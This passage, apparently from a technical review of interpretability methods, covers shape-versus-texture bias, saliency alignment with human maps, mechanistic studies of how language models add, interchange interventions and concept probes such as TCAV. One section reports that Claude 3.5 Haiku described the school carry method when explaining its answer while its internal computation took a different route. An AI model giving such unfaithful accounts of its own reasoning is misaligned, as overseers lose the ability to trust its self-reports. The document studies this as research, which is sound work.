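Error consistency can show that a model and people use different strategies, but not what the difference is. To identify it, the analyst needs a specific hypothesis about the model's strategy and inputs on which that strategy would give a different answer from the human one. For example, if the hypothesis is that the model recognises wolves by the snow in the background, the analyst can test it with a picture of a wolf on grass.

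Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, did this for shape and texture. They took 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures and used an image-blending method called style transfer to make 1,280 combinations, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each one for 300 milliseconds and then picked one of 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The usual score, called shape bias, is

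shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

and leaves out answers that match neither. People scored 95.9 per cent and ResNet-50 scored 22.1 per cent. In other words, people nearly always called the picture a cat, and the network usually called it an elephant.

The same study showed why accuracy on ordinary photographs had not revealed this. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the shape of most objects, put the right category among its top five guesses 70 per cent of the time. A network of this kind scored only 10 per cent on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, where texture no longer indicates the category. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 on the repainted photographs raised its shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent.

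If a model relies on texture where people rely on shape, a human-written explanation that cites the shape is wrong for those answers. This inference requires both cues to be visible and separate, which several later papers dispute. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the texture cues also carried colour and pieces of outline. It adds that answering by clicking on icons of the objects may have steered people towards shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the cues. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, where 1 is perfect agreement.

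Kim and colleagues also object to the score. A model that identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80 and 20 per cent. When image networks could choose from all the categories they had learned instead of just 16, they named the shape in 4 per cent of the pictures and the texture in 21 per cent. Most answers matched neither cue, so the score was based on a minority of the pictures. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture from the background raised the score of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs had. These objections cast doubt on the size of the original gap, but they don't show that the networks used shape as people do.

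Models that combine vision and language have narrowed the gap with people. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports shape biases between 52.9 and 73.8 per cent when such models answered multiple-choice questions about the pictures. The models tested, such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are now several generations old. Rewording the prompt alone could lower the shape bias to 49 per cent or raise it to 72 per cent, with little effect on accuracy. A result or an explanation obtained with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

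A model can pass this test and still make different errors from people. Wolff and colleagues list a shape bias of 99 per cent for Imagen, a Google image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures, compared with 96 per cent for people. Yet Imagen's errors matched people's less closely (κ = 0.31) than people's errors matched each other's (κ = 0.43). The high shape bias shows that shape usually outweighed texture when the two conflicted, but not which aspects of shape the model used or how it combined them. The test also covers only the rival strategy the analyst thought of, so a model that relies on shape in these pictures might still rely on snow in others.

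### Comparing the image regions that people and models rely on

An analyst can compare regions without having a rival hypothesis in advance. The analyst maps the parts of a picture that matter to people and the parts that matter to the model, then measures how well the two maps match. For the snow classifier, the model's map would cover the background and the human map would cover the animal.

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses human maps from two online games. In Clicktionary, one player uncovers the parts of a picture that seem most useful for recognising the object, and a second player tries to name the object as quickly as possible. ClickMe works the same way, except that a neural network does the guessing, which made it possible to collect maps for 196,499 pictures. The maps record what people *believe*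 is important for recognition. For animals, people mostly chose parts of the face.

For the models, Fel and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the network's output. For each picture, they correlated the network's map with the human map, then divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the human players. The highest alignment score among 84 networks was 38 per cent. The most accurate network, ConvNext, classified 85.8 per cent of pictures correctly but scored 22 per cent. Among the newer and more accurate networks, alignment with people fell as accuracy rose.

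They also tested how people use these regions by giving 199 people about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1 and 100 per cent of the important pixels visible. Here too, more accurate networks were less like people.

The proposed remedy, the neural harmonizer, is a form of rationale supervision that compares the network's saliency map with the human map during training. Four networks trained this way were more accurate and better aligned with people than ordinary versions. But because the training rewards a match between the maps, a good match is weaker evidence that the network has come to share people's strategy.

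A poor match between maps can have causes other than a different strategy. A saliency map measures sensitivity to tiny changes, and another method might highlight different regions of the same picture. Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle. When Fel and colleagues used the average human map as a prediction for every picture, only 42 of the 84 networks did better. A good match is also limited evidence, because a model and a person might both depend on the wolf's head, with the model using its fur and the person using its muzzle.

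The trend that Fel and colleagues found has continued on some measures. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that alignment with primate vision is levelling off or declining on three benchmarks as networks reach or exceed human accuracy. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compared how people and models spanning a decade described scenes. Recent models made fewer errors of every type, but a remaining significant difference suggests that they sometimes rely on different regions of a scene than people do.

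Comparisons with eye movements are more encouraging. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, told Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 either to search for an object or to view a scene freely, across 4,887 scenes. The models' predictions matched people's gaze better when the people had the same goal, even in scenes that did not contain the object. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a map marking only the centre of the picture predicted gaze well, but all four models it tested against this map still matched people's gaze after the researchers corrected for the centre.

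Some of these studies measure a model's knowledge of people rather than its own strategy. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) asked GPT-4o to predict which parts of a scene would attract attention. Its predictions correlated at 0.515 with where people looked. Like the human simulator in the vault example, a model could predict human attention well while using other regions for its own decisions.

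Even a map taken from inside a model depends on which attention heads the analyst includes. These are components that each draw information from selected parts of the input. *Gaze Heads* (2026) found that only 100 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B followed the region the model was describing at that moment. When the researchers redirected those heads to another part of the picture, the model's answer switched to that part 83.1 per cent of the time, against 16.7 per cent by chance. Redirecting randomly chosen other heads did not have this effect. A map averaged over all the heads would mix the 100 that steer the answer with more than a thousand others, and could differ from a human map for that reason alone.

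## Looking inside the model for the strategy it uses

Every correct method of addition gives the same sum for the same two numbers, so researchers can't tell from right answers which method a model uses. They have to examine the steps between input and output. Arithmetic is a good subject for this because schools teach an exact procedure to compare those steps against. To add 36 and 59, a child adds the last digits (6 + 9 = 15), writes down the 5, carries the 1 and adds it to the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which gives 95.

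A model's wrong answers can hint at the strategy it uses. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) sorted the mistakes that Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, made on long additions. Between 63 and 92 per cent came from misaligning the two numbers or from misjudging a borderline carry, for example carrying a 1 when two digits add up to 9. A child who has just worked out that two digits make 9 has little reason to carry, but a system that only estimates whether the lower digits produce a carry would make mistakes in just these borderline cases. Many kinds of estimate would produce such errors, though, so the errors don't show which one a model uses.

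### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such a model usually take part in many unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a substitute network to reproduce the neurons' output using 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. They named each feature after the inputs that activate it. For arithmetic, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others on a given prompt.

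The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main pathways:

- One handles approximate size. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92.
- The other handles the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "lookup table" feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for sums that end in 5.

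The model determines the answer from an estimate of the sum, 92, and the sum's last digit, 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is three away, while 85 is seven away. Like most people, the model has memorised the sums of single digits. It doesn't need to carry, because an estimate within four of the true sum is enough to identify the correct tens digit.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Yet the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in text, but learns to add by having its weights adjusted to get answers right. Its reply is therefore plausible but not faithful, and a caption fitted to human explanations can have the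 same fault.

The graph is a hypothesis about Claude because its features belong to the substitute network. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. They test the graphs by intervening on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that this check is partly independent of the substitute, since a wrong graph would tend to predict effects that do not appear in the original model's output.

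In one such test, the model had to predict the year in a journal citation for volume 36 of *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, whose last digit matches that of 9 + 9 = 18. This is good evidence that the feature sets the last digit, but it is no evidence against a carry, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1 and the school method also predicts 1998.

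### Adding with angles

Small networks can learn another method that no school teaches. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock face: five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. They proposed that the networks turn each number into an angle and add the angles, a method since named the Clock algorithm. A network can store an angle as its sine and cosine, and could combine two angles with identities such as

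cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this method in three general-purpose language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the activation for a number *a* is well described by a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A straight line combined with a circle makes a helix, so this shape is called a generalised helix. On the circle with T = 10, the angle depends only on the last digit. 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, the two numbers are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. An imprecise reading of the second circle would give the approximate size, and the first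 circle would give the last digit, much as in Claude's two pathways. This method has no carry either, because the full turn on the first circle doesn't change the position.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a sum, replaced the activation for its first number with the helix for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. In GPT-J, the score rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the other number's real activation and 6.13 when they used a standard statistical compression of the same size as the helix. Deleting the helix from the activation hurt the model's addition about as much as deleting the whole activation.

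In GPT-J, they could also assign stages to layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position in the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a + b*, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. They could not isolate the operation that combines the two helices, and neither could Nanda and colleagues in the small networks, so the trigonometric identity is a guess at that step. Other researchers have found small networks that do modular addition by a different algorithm, called "Pizza", so finding angles inside a model is not enough to establish which algorithm it uses.

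### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models have no single procedure for arithmetic. They examined individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In the smaller Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to answer most problems. Many of these neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern. One activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this neuron and others each add a little to the score of 158, until 158 has the highest score.

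The researchers sorted the neurons into types, such as "the first number is even" or "the result lies in this range", and switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell more on problems that fitted the type, dropping by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, than on problems that did not. The drop was not larger partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. Accuracy fell much more when the researchers switched off neurons from several types that applied to the same problem.

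This method also relies on human labels. The researchers defined the types after inspecting plots of the neurons' activity, and counted a neuron as belonging to a type if the overlap exceeded 0.6. They acknowledge the risk of imposing human abstractions on the model. Still, the knockouts would have failed if the labels had been unrelated to what the neurons contribute.

In all of these studies, the model computes several partial facts about the answer in parallel and combines them near the end, rather than working through the digits from right to left with a carry.

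The two groups disagree about whether the partial facts come from one procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark derive them from a single geometric shape, a helix, while Nikankin and colleagues consider such periodic features only part of a more complex mechanism. Both groups examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. The level of description may explain some of it, since a neuron that responds to the circle with T = 10 will look like a last-digit heuristic when someone plots its activity. But the helix does not explain everything. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the values of GPT-J's important neurons with values calculated from helix-based formulas, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real values. The helix also did worse than the standard compression on integer division and on multiplying by 1.5. Kantamneni and Tegmark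 accept that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods the model combines.

### Swapping a variable between two inputs

A more direct way to tell which of two strategies a model uses is to find an internal variable that they use differently, copy its value from one input's run into another's, and check which strategy would produce the new answer. Suppose we want to know whether a model adds by the school method or by combining an estimate with a last digit. Both methods use the sum of the ones digits to get the last digit, but only the school method also uses it to get the carry.

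Suppose an analyst tries to change the model's answer to 36 + 59, the base input, using a value from 31 + 52, the source input. The ones digits add to 15 in the base and 3 in the source. The analyst runs the model on the source, records the part of the activation that holds the sum of the ones digits, and inserts it into the run on the base.

| After the swap | School method | Estimate and last digit |
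|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ones digits | 3 | 3 |
| Last digit of the answer | 3 | 3 |
| What determines the tens | 3 + 5 with no carry | an estimate near 92 |
| Predicted answer | 83 | 93 |

An answer of 83 would support the school method, and 93 would support the estimate. If the model still answered 95, either the analyst looked in the wrong place or the model does not depend on this variable. Any other number would count against both strategies as written. The two predictions differ only if the source changes the carry.

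This kind of swap is an interchange intervention. In general, a strategy with one internal variable first computes v = f(x) from the input and then the answer y = g(x, v). After a swap from source *s* to base *b*, it predicts

g( x_b, f(x_s) )

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network's answer matches this prediction. If they match on every pair, the strategy is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model that responds to the same interventions in the same way.

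It is hard to find where the network holds the variable, because it is rarely in a distinct group of neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, distributed alignment search. The analyst trains an alignment map φ, an invertible function, usually a rotation, that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates. She swaps some of the coordinates, then applies the inverse of φ to get back an activation. Training adjusts φ so that the network's answers after the swap match the strategy's predictions as often as possible.

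The alignment map learns from targets that come from a person's hypothesis, as a probe does, but unlike a probe it requires the target model itself to produce the predicted answer.

### The search for a carry

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the school method of carrying digits as a candidate strategy for two-digit addition. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give an example of the swap used to test for it. The base sum is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source sum is 18 + 11 = 29, which does not. Replacing the base's carry value with the source's should lower the base answer to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of such sums right, but rotations did not find a variable in it that behaves this way. *MIB* notes that the models may not contain one.

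*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found a similar result with Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on longer sums. Linear probes could read the carries from the model's activations. Dalton then swapped carries between 64 pairs of problems, chosen so that exactly one digit of the answer should change. Swaps made with distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of cases early in the model's post-training and in 12.5 per cent at the end. Copying whole activations never produced it. A concept probe for "carry" would have scored well on this model, and its builder might have concluded that the model adds as people do.

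A failed search does not prove that the carry is missing. Dalton points out that the model might spread it over many places or store it non-linearly, or that the interventions might have targeted the wrong layer. An answer of 93 in the example above would therefore be more informative than a failure to obtain 83, because a rival strategy would have predicted 93.

The same model may also use carries when it writes out its working. Dalton blocked the model's access to individual statements in its written solutions and measured how much the later text changed. In the fully trained version, blocking statements about carries changed the later text more than blocking randomly chosen ones. Claude gave its account of carrying the 1 after it had answered 95, so that text could not have contributed to the answer. An explanation of how a model adds in a single step may therefore be wrong for the same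 model when it reasons in writing, and vice versa.

### Several strategies at once

Feature swaps are hardest to interpret when a model runs several strategies in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their attribution graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also showed a shortcut to Austin that did not depend on identifying the state. Had the shortcut been stronger, the same swap might have left the answer unchanged, and an analyst could have wrongly concluded that Texas played no part.

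In arithmetic, knocking out one type of heuristic has a modest effect for the same reason. A single accuracy figure for one strategy doesn't show when a model is mixing several. It is more useful to count how many swapped answers match each candidate strategy and how many match none, and to check whether these proportions change with the kind of input.

### Alignment maps that fit too much

An alignment map can also make a strategy appear to fit when the model does not use it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the map φ may be any invertible function, almost any strategy for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main condition is that different inputs always produce different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for a common type of language model. A sufficiently flexible map can then carry out the strategy itself by identifying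 the two original inputs from the swapped coordinates, computing the strategy's answer, and producing an activation that makes the network give that answer.

The paper's experiments show that training can find such maps. In one task, a model must complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct completion is "Juana". The candidate strategy has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, accuracy came close to 100 per cent only after the model had finished training.

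When the researchers tested a non-linear map on names that were not in its training data, accuracy was low. The map had learned about particular names rather than a variable that the model uses for any name.

Restricting φ to linear functions avoids this problem but may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of such a variable in a large pretrained language model, although some researchers have reported one in a small model trained on the board game Othello. Flexible maps are tempting because they score higher. In the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which was based on *MIB*, methods with non-linear components were substantially better at locating causal variables. Given the results on random networks, a higher score may come from a better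 search for the variable or from a map that computes more of it itself.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in activation space. Activations differ along the first direction according to some property of the input, and moving an activation along the second changes the output. Joining the two makes it look as if the property controls the output.

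The researchers demonstrated this with the rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are", which no competent speaker of English follows. They trained a linear map for the language model Pythia-1b. When they used this map to swap the subject's gender, the model shifted towards the verb that the rule requires.

The researchers then applied the same kind of map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, to the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. This time they found a "carry" that, when swapped, often changed the answer by 10, as the school method predicts. But the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The corresponding directions could be aligned for subject-verb number agreement, a rule the model does follow. The researchers could also link the carry to changes in the answer by amounts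 other than 10, which makes no sense as arithmetic.

Finally, they deleted the two dimensions that held the supposed carry. Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1. Deleting the helix from GPT-J had severely damaged its addition, so the evidence that GPT-J uses the helix is much stronger than the evidence that Llama uses this carry. But language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so a small drop in accuracy does not completely rule out that the model normally uses that part.

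## Fitting and checking concept probes

A probe can detect a concept that the model hardly seems to use, like the carries in Olmo-3-7B. An analyst therefore has to check both what the probe has learned and whether the model uses it. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) is a popular procedure that goes beyond measuring the probe's accuracy by estimating how the concept affects the model's answers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced it for image classifiers.

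### From labelled examples to a sensitivity score

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras.

1. She collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. They need not come from the classifier's training data, and "striped" need not be one of its categories. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
2. She chooses a layer, runs all the pictures through the network and records the activations.
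3. She fits a linear probe that separates the two groups of activations and reads off its concept activation vector *v*, scaled to length 1 and pointing to the striped side.
4. For each zebra photograph *x*, she calculates how the zebra score would respond if the activation moved a tiny distance along *v*.
5. She counts the share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise. This share is the TCAV score.

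The quantity in step 4 is the conceptual sensitivity,

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where *f(x)* is the activation, *h* is the rest of the network, which turns the activation into a zebra score, and ∇h is the gradient, a list of how strongly the score responds to each number in the activation. If the concept has nothing to do with the class, the TCAV score should be around 0.5.

The score uses only the sign of S(x), so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against concept-based tools, describes a version that averages S(x) over the pictures the network assigns to the class.

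Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. The analyst therefore repeats the fit, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keeps the concept only if the TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image network, this test removed vectors for "dotted" that had scored highly for zebras. To get a vector for what distinguishes stripes from similar textures, the analyst can also replace the random pictures with pictures of dotted and meshed things.

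The TCAV paper tested the method on networks whose strategy could be checked independently. Four networks were trained on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with captions such as "cab" written on them, and the captions were wrong at a different rate for each network. A network that relies on the caption should do badly on photographs without one. By this test, all four networks recognised cabs mainly from the image, while for cucumbers the balance between image and caption varied. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. Fifty people who used saliency maps to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more were right only 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

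TCAV can also show where a model's strategy differs from a human's. One model graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. For mild cases, TCAV gave a relatively high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor who reviewed the results wanted it to give these aneurysms less weight. A probe fitted to human labels can reveal such differences only if its vector represents the concept that the label names.

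Suppose a layer of the fictional snow model holds two numbers, one for snout length and one for snow, and the wolf score is twice the second number. The gradient is (0, 2). If the analyst's examples show long and short snouts equally often on snow and on grass, her vector for "long snout" is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is correctly 0. If all the long snouts are on snow and all the short ones on grass, both numbers separate the groups equally well, and the vector is about (0.71, 0.71). The sensitivity is then about 1.4 for every photograph and the TCAV score is 1, so she wrongly concludes that the model relies on snouts. Repeating the fit with more pictures of the same kind would give the same wrong answer.

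### Probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how easily a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies its concept. They probed ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and buildings. For horses, their procedure went as follows:

1. Train a standard probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without.
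2. Run it on further pictures without horses until it has wrongly reported a horse in 50 of them.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from the original 50 pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on new pictures, half of which contain a horse.

The second probe's training images contain no horses. Its positive examples might show empty pastures. Over the 148 concepts, these false-positive probes still averaged 74 per cent accuracy at detecting the real concept, compared with 81 per cent for the standard probes and 50 per cent for guessing. The two vectors for each concept also pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts that often occur together, had a similarity of 0.44.

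The accuracy figure matters more than the similarity between the vectors. Some of that similarity is built in, because the standard probe chose the pictures that the second probe learned from. Some false positives could also show animals that share real features with horses. But a probe can reach 74 per cent accuracy without a single example of its concept, so 81 per cent is weak evidence that a probe has learned the concept.

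The standard probes separated the training pictures perfectly for all 148 concepts. An activation contains far more numbers than there were training pictures, so many different boundaries would have done the same, and nothing in the training favoured a boundary based on the object over one based on its surroundings.

### Testing a probe on unusual backgrounds

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures to supplement accuracy, including hard accuracy and the segmentation score. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after the analyst replaces the background of each test picture with a random one that does not contain the concept. A horse probe that detects pasture instead should fail when the horse is shown somewhere else. The segmentation score relies on the probe being linear, which makes its output a sum of contributions from different positions in the picture. The score is the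 share of the positive contributions that comes from inside the object's outline.

The researchers compared standard probes with several alternatives. One takes the average activation for pictures with the concept and subtracts the average for pictures without it. Another learns to predict the object's outline. They also built versions that sum each feature over the whole picture, so the probe can't give a feature more weight in one part of the picture than in another.

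| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Standard, ignoring position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Trained on outlines, ignoring position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |

On random backgrounds, the standard probe did little better than guessing. An analyst who chose a probe by ordinary accuracy would have rejected both probes trained on outlines, even though they held up best on these images. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from ResNet-50, which could have trouble with objects in unusual settings, such as a horse pasted into a kitchen. Since even the best probe reached only 60.7 per cent, the experiment doesn't show how much of the concept a linear probe could have recovered from these images.

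The remaining measure, augmentation robustness, checks how much the probe's output changes when the analyst flips the picture, removes its colour, adds noise or replaces the background. It compares the change along the concept vector with the total change Δz in the activation:

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

All the probes scored above 0.9, but even a random vector would score highly, because almost any two directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly at right angles.

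Maps of where a probe finds its evidence can reveal problems that no one thought to test for. The standard probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Probes that ignore position were much less prone to this. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add that researchers routinely inspect directions that an algorithm has found without labels, because they have to work out what the directions mean, but rarely question a direction that comes with a label.

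A contaminated vector can still contain some of the intended concept. When TCAV scores for "dog" were computed across all 1,000 of ResNet-50's categories, moving along the vector raised the model's scores for dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time and for most other categories about half the time. But the dog breeds did not stand out in several late layers, even though concepts are usually easier to separate there. Choosing the layer where the probe is most accurate can therefore produce a worse explanation.

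### The choice of pictures

The analyst's choice of pictures determines which correlations the probe can learn. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) fitted concept vectors to the same ResNet-18 scene classifier using two labelled image collections, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. For 32 concepts labelled in both collections, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors was only about 0.08. It was 0.006 for "bag" and 0.267 for "ceiling", the highest of the five examples they list.

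Ramaswamy and colleagues found that both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92.0 per cent on ADE20k and 88.1 per cent on Pascal. The AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it. Because many directions separate the same pictures, the two vectors for a concept can both succeed and still lead to different explanations of the network.

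Other concept-based methods were just as sensitive to the collection. One method predicts the network's answer from the objects people have labelled in the picture. It explained the category "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals and ice rinks when it used ADE20k, and by playthings and roads when it used Pascal. Another method names individual neurons after the concepts that activate them. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the collection. For example, it named neuron 239 after pool tables with ADE20k and after horses with Pascal.

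Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a collection that resembles the target model's training data. Such a collection makes the explanation more relevant to the pictures the model normally handles, but it also reproduces their correlations. For the wolf classifier, it would show almost every long snout against snow. The analyst needs typical pictures to learn how the model behaves in normal use, and atypical ones to separate the concept from the features that usually appear with it.

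They also question whether networks build their answers from the concepts in these explanations. If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets and bathtubs, those objects should be at least as easy to read from its activations as "bathroom" is. They trained linear classifiers on a ResNet-18's activations and found the reverse. Median average precision, adjusted for how common each label is, was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene categories. One explanation of "bathroom" cited toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of them harder to learn than "bathroom". The network might still use a rough version of "toilet", but the human label would then describe it poorly.

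### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed because it learned the labelling task by itself, with the activations serving only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this in language models. In their main example, a probe learns to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is

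selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe trained on ELMo, an early language model, labelled 97.2 per cent of words correctly, and a probe with one hidden layer labelled 97.3 per cent correctly. On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2 per cent and the larger probe 92.8 per cent. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's two scores, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe could memorise nearly anything, so its high accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

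Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe that memorises.

Later papers disputed how well control tasks measure this. Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task gives "love" the same label in every sentence, although it can be a noun or a verb. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task, which makes it quite unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although another of the study's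 tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for random labels. If the activations clearly represent which word the model is reading, they contain most of what a probe needs for the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how briefly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which removes the need to tune each probe for selectivity.

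A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that predict whether patching in an activation from the model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so position alone can't explain their success.

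Passing a control task shows that the concept is encoded in the activations and not just learned by the probe, but the target model may still not use it. Ravichander and colleagues found that networks retained verb tense even when it could not help with their task. No relevant word appeared in both the training and test sets for the probes, so memorising words can't explain why the probes succeeded.

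The researchers also ran an artificial version of the experiment. A network received two strings of the letters *a* and *b* and had to decide whether both began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance. It did worse on networks with smaller activations, which had less room for irrelevant information. Larger probes were not reliably more accurate, so restricting probe size would not have solved the problem.

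### Removing the concept

A more direct test of whether a model uses a concept is to delete it from the activations and see whether the answers change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the deletion is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

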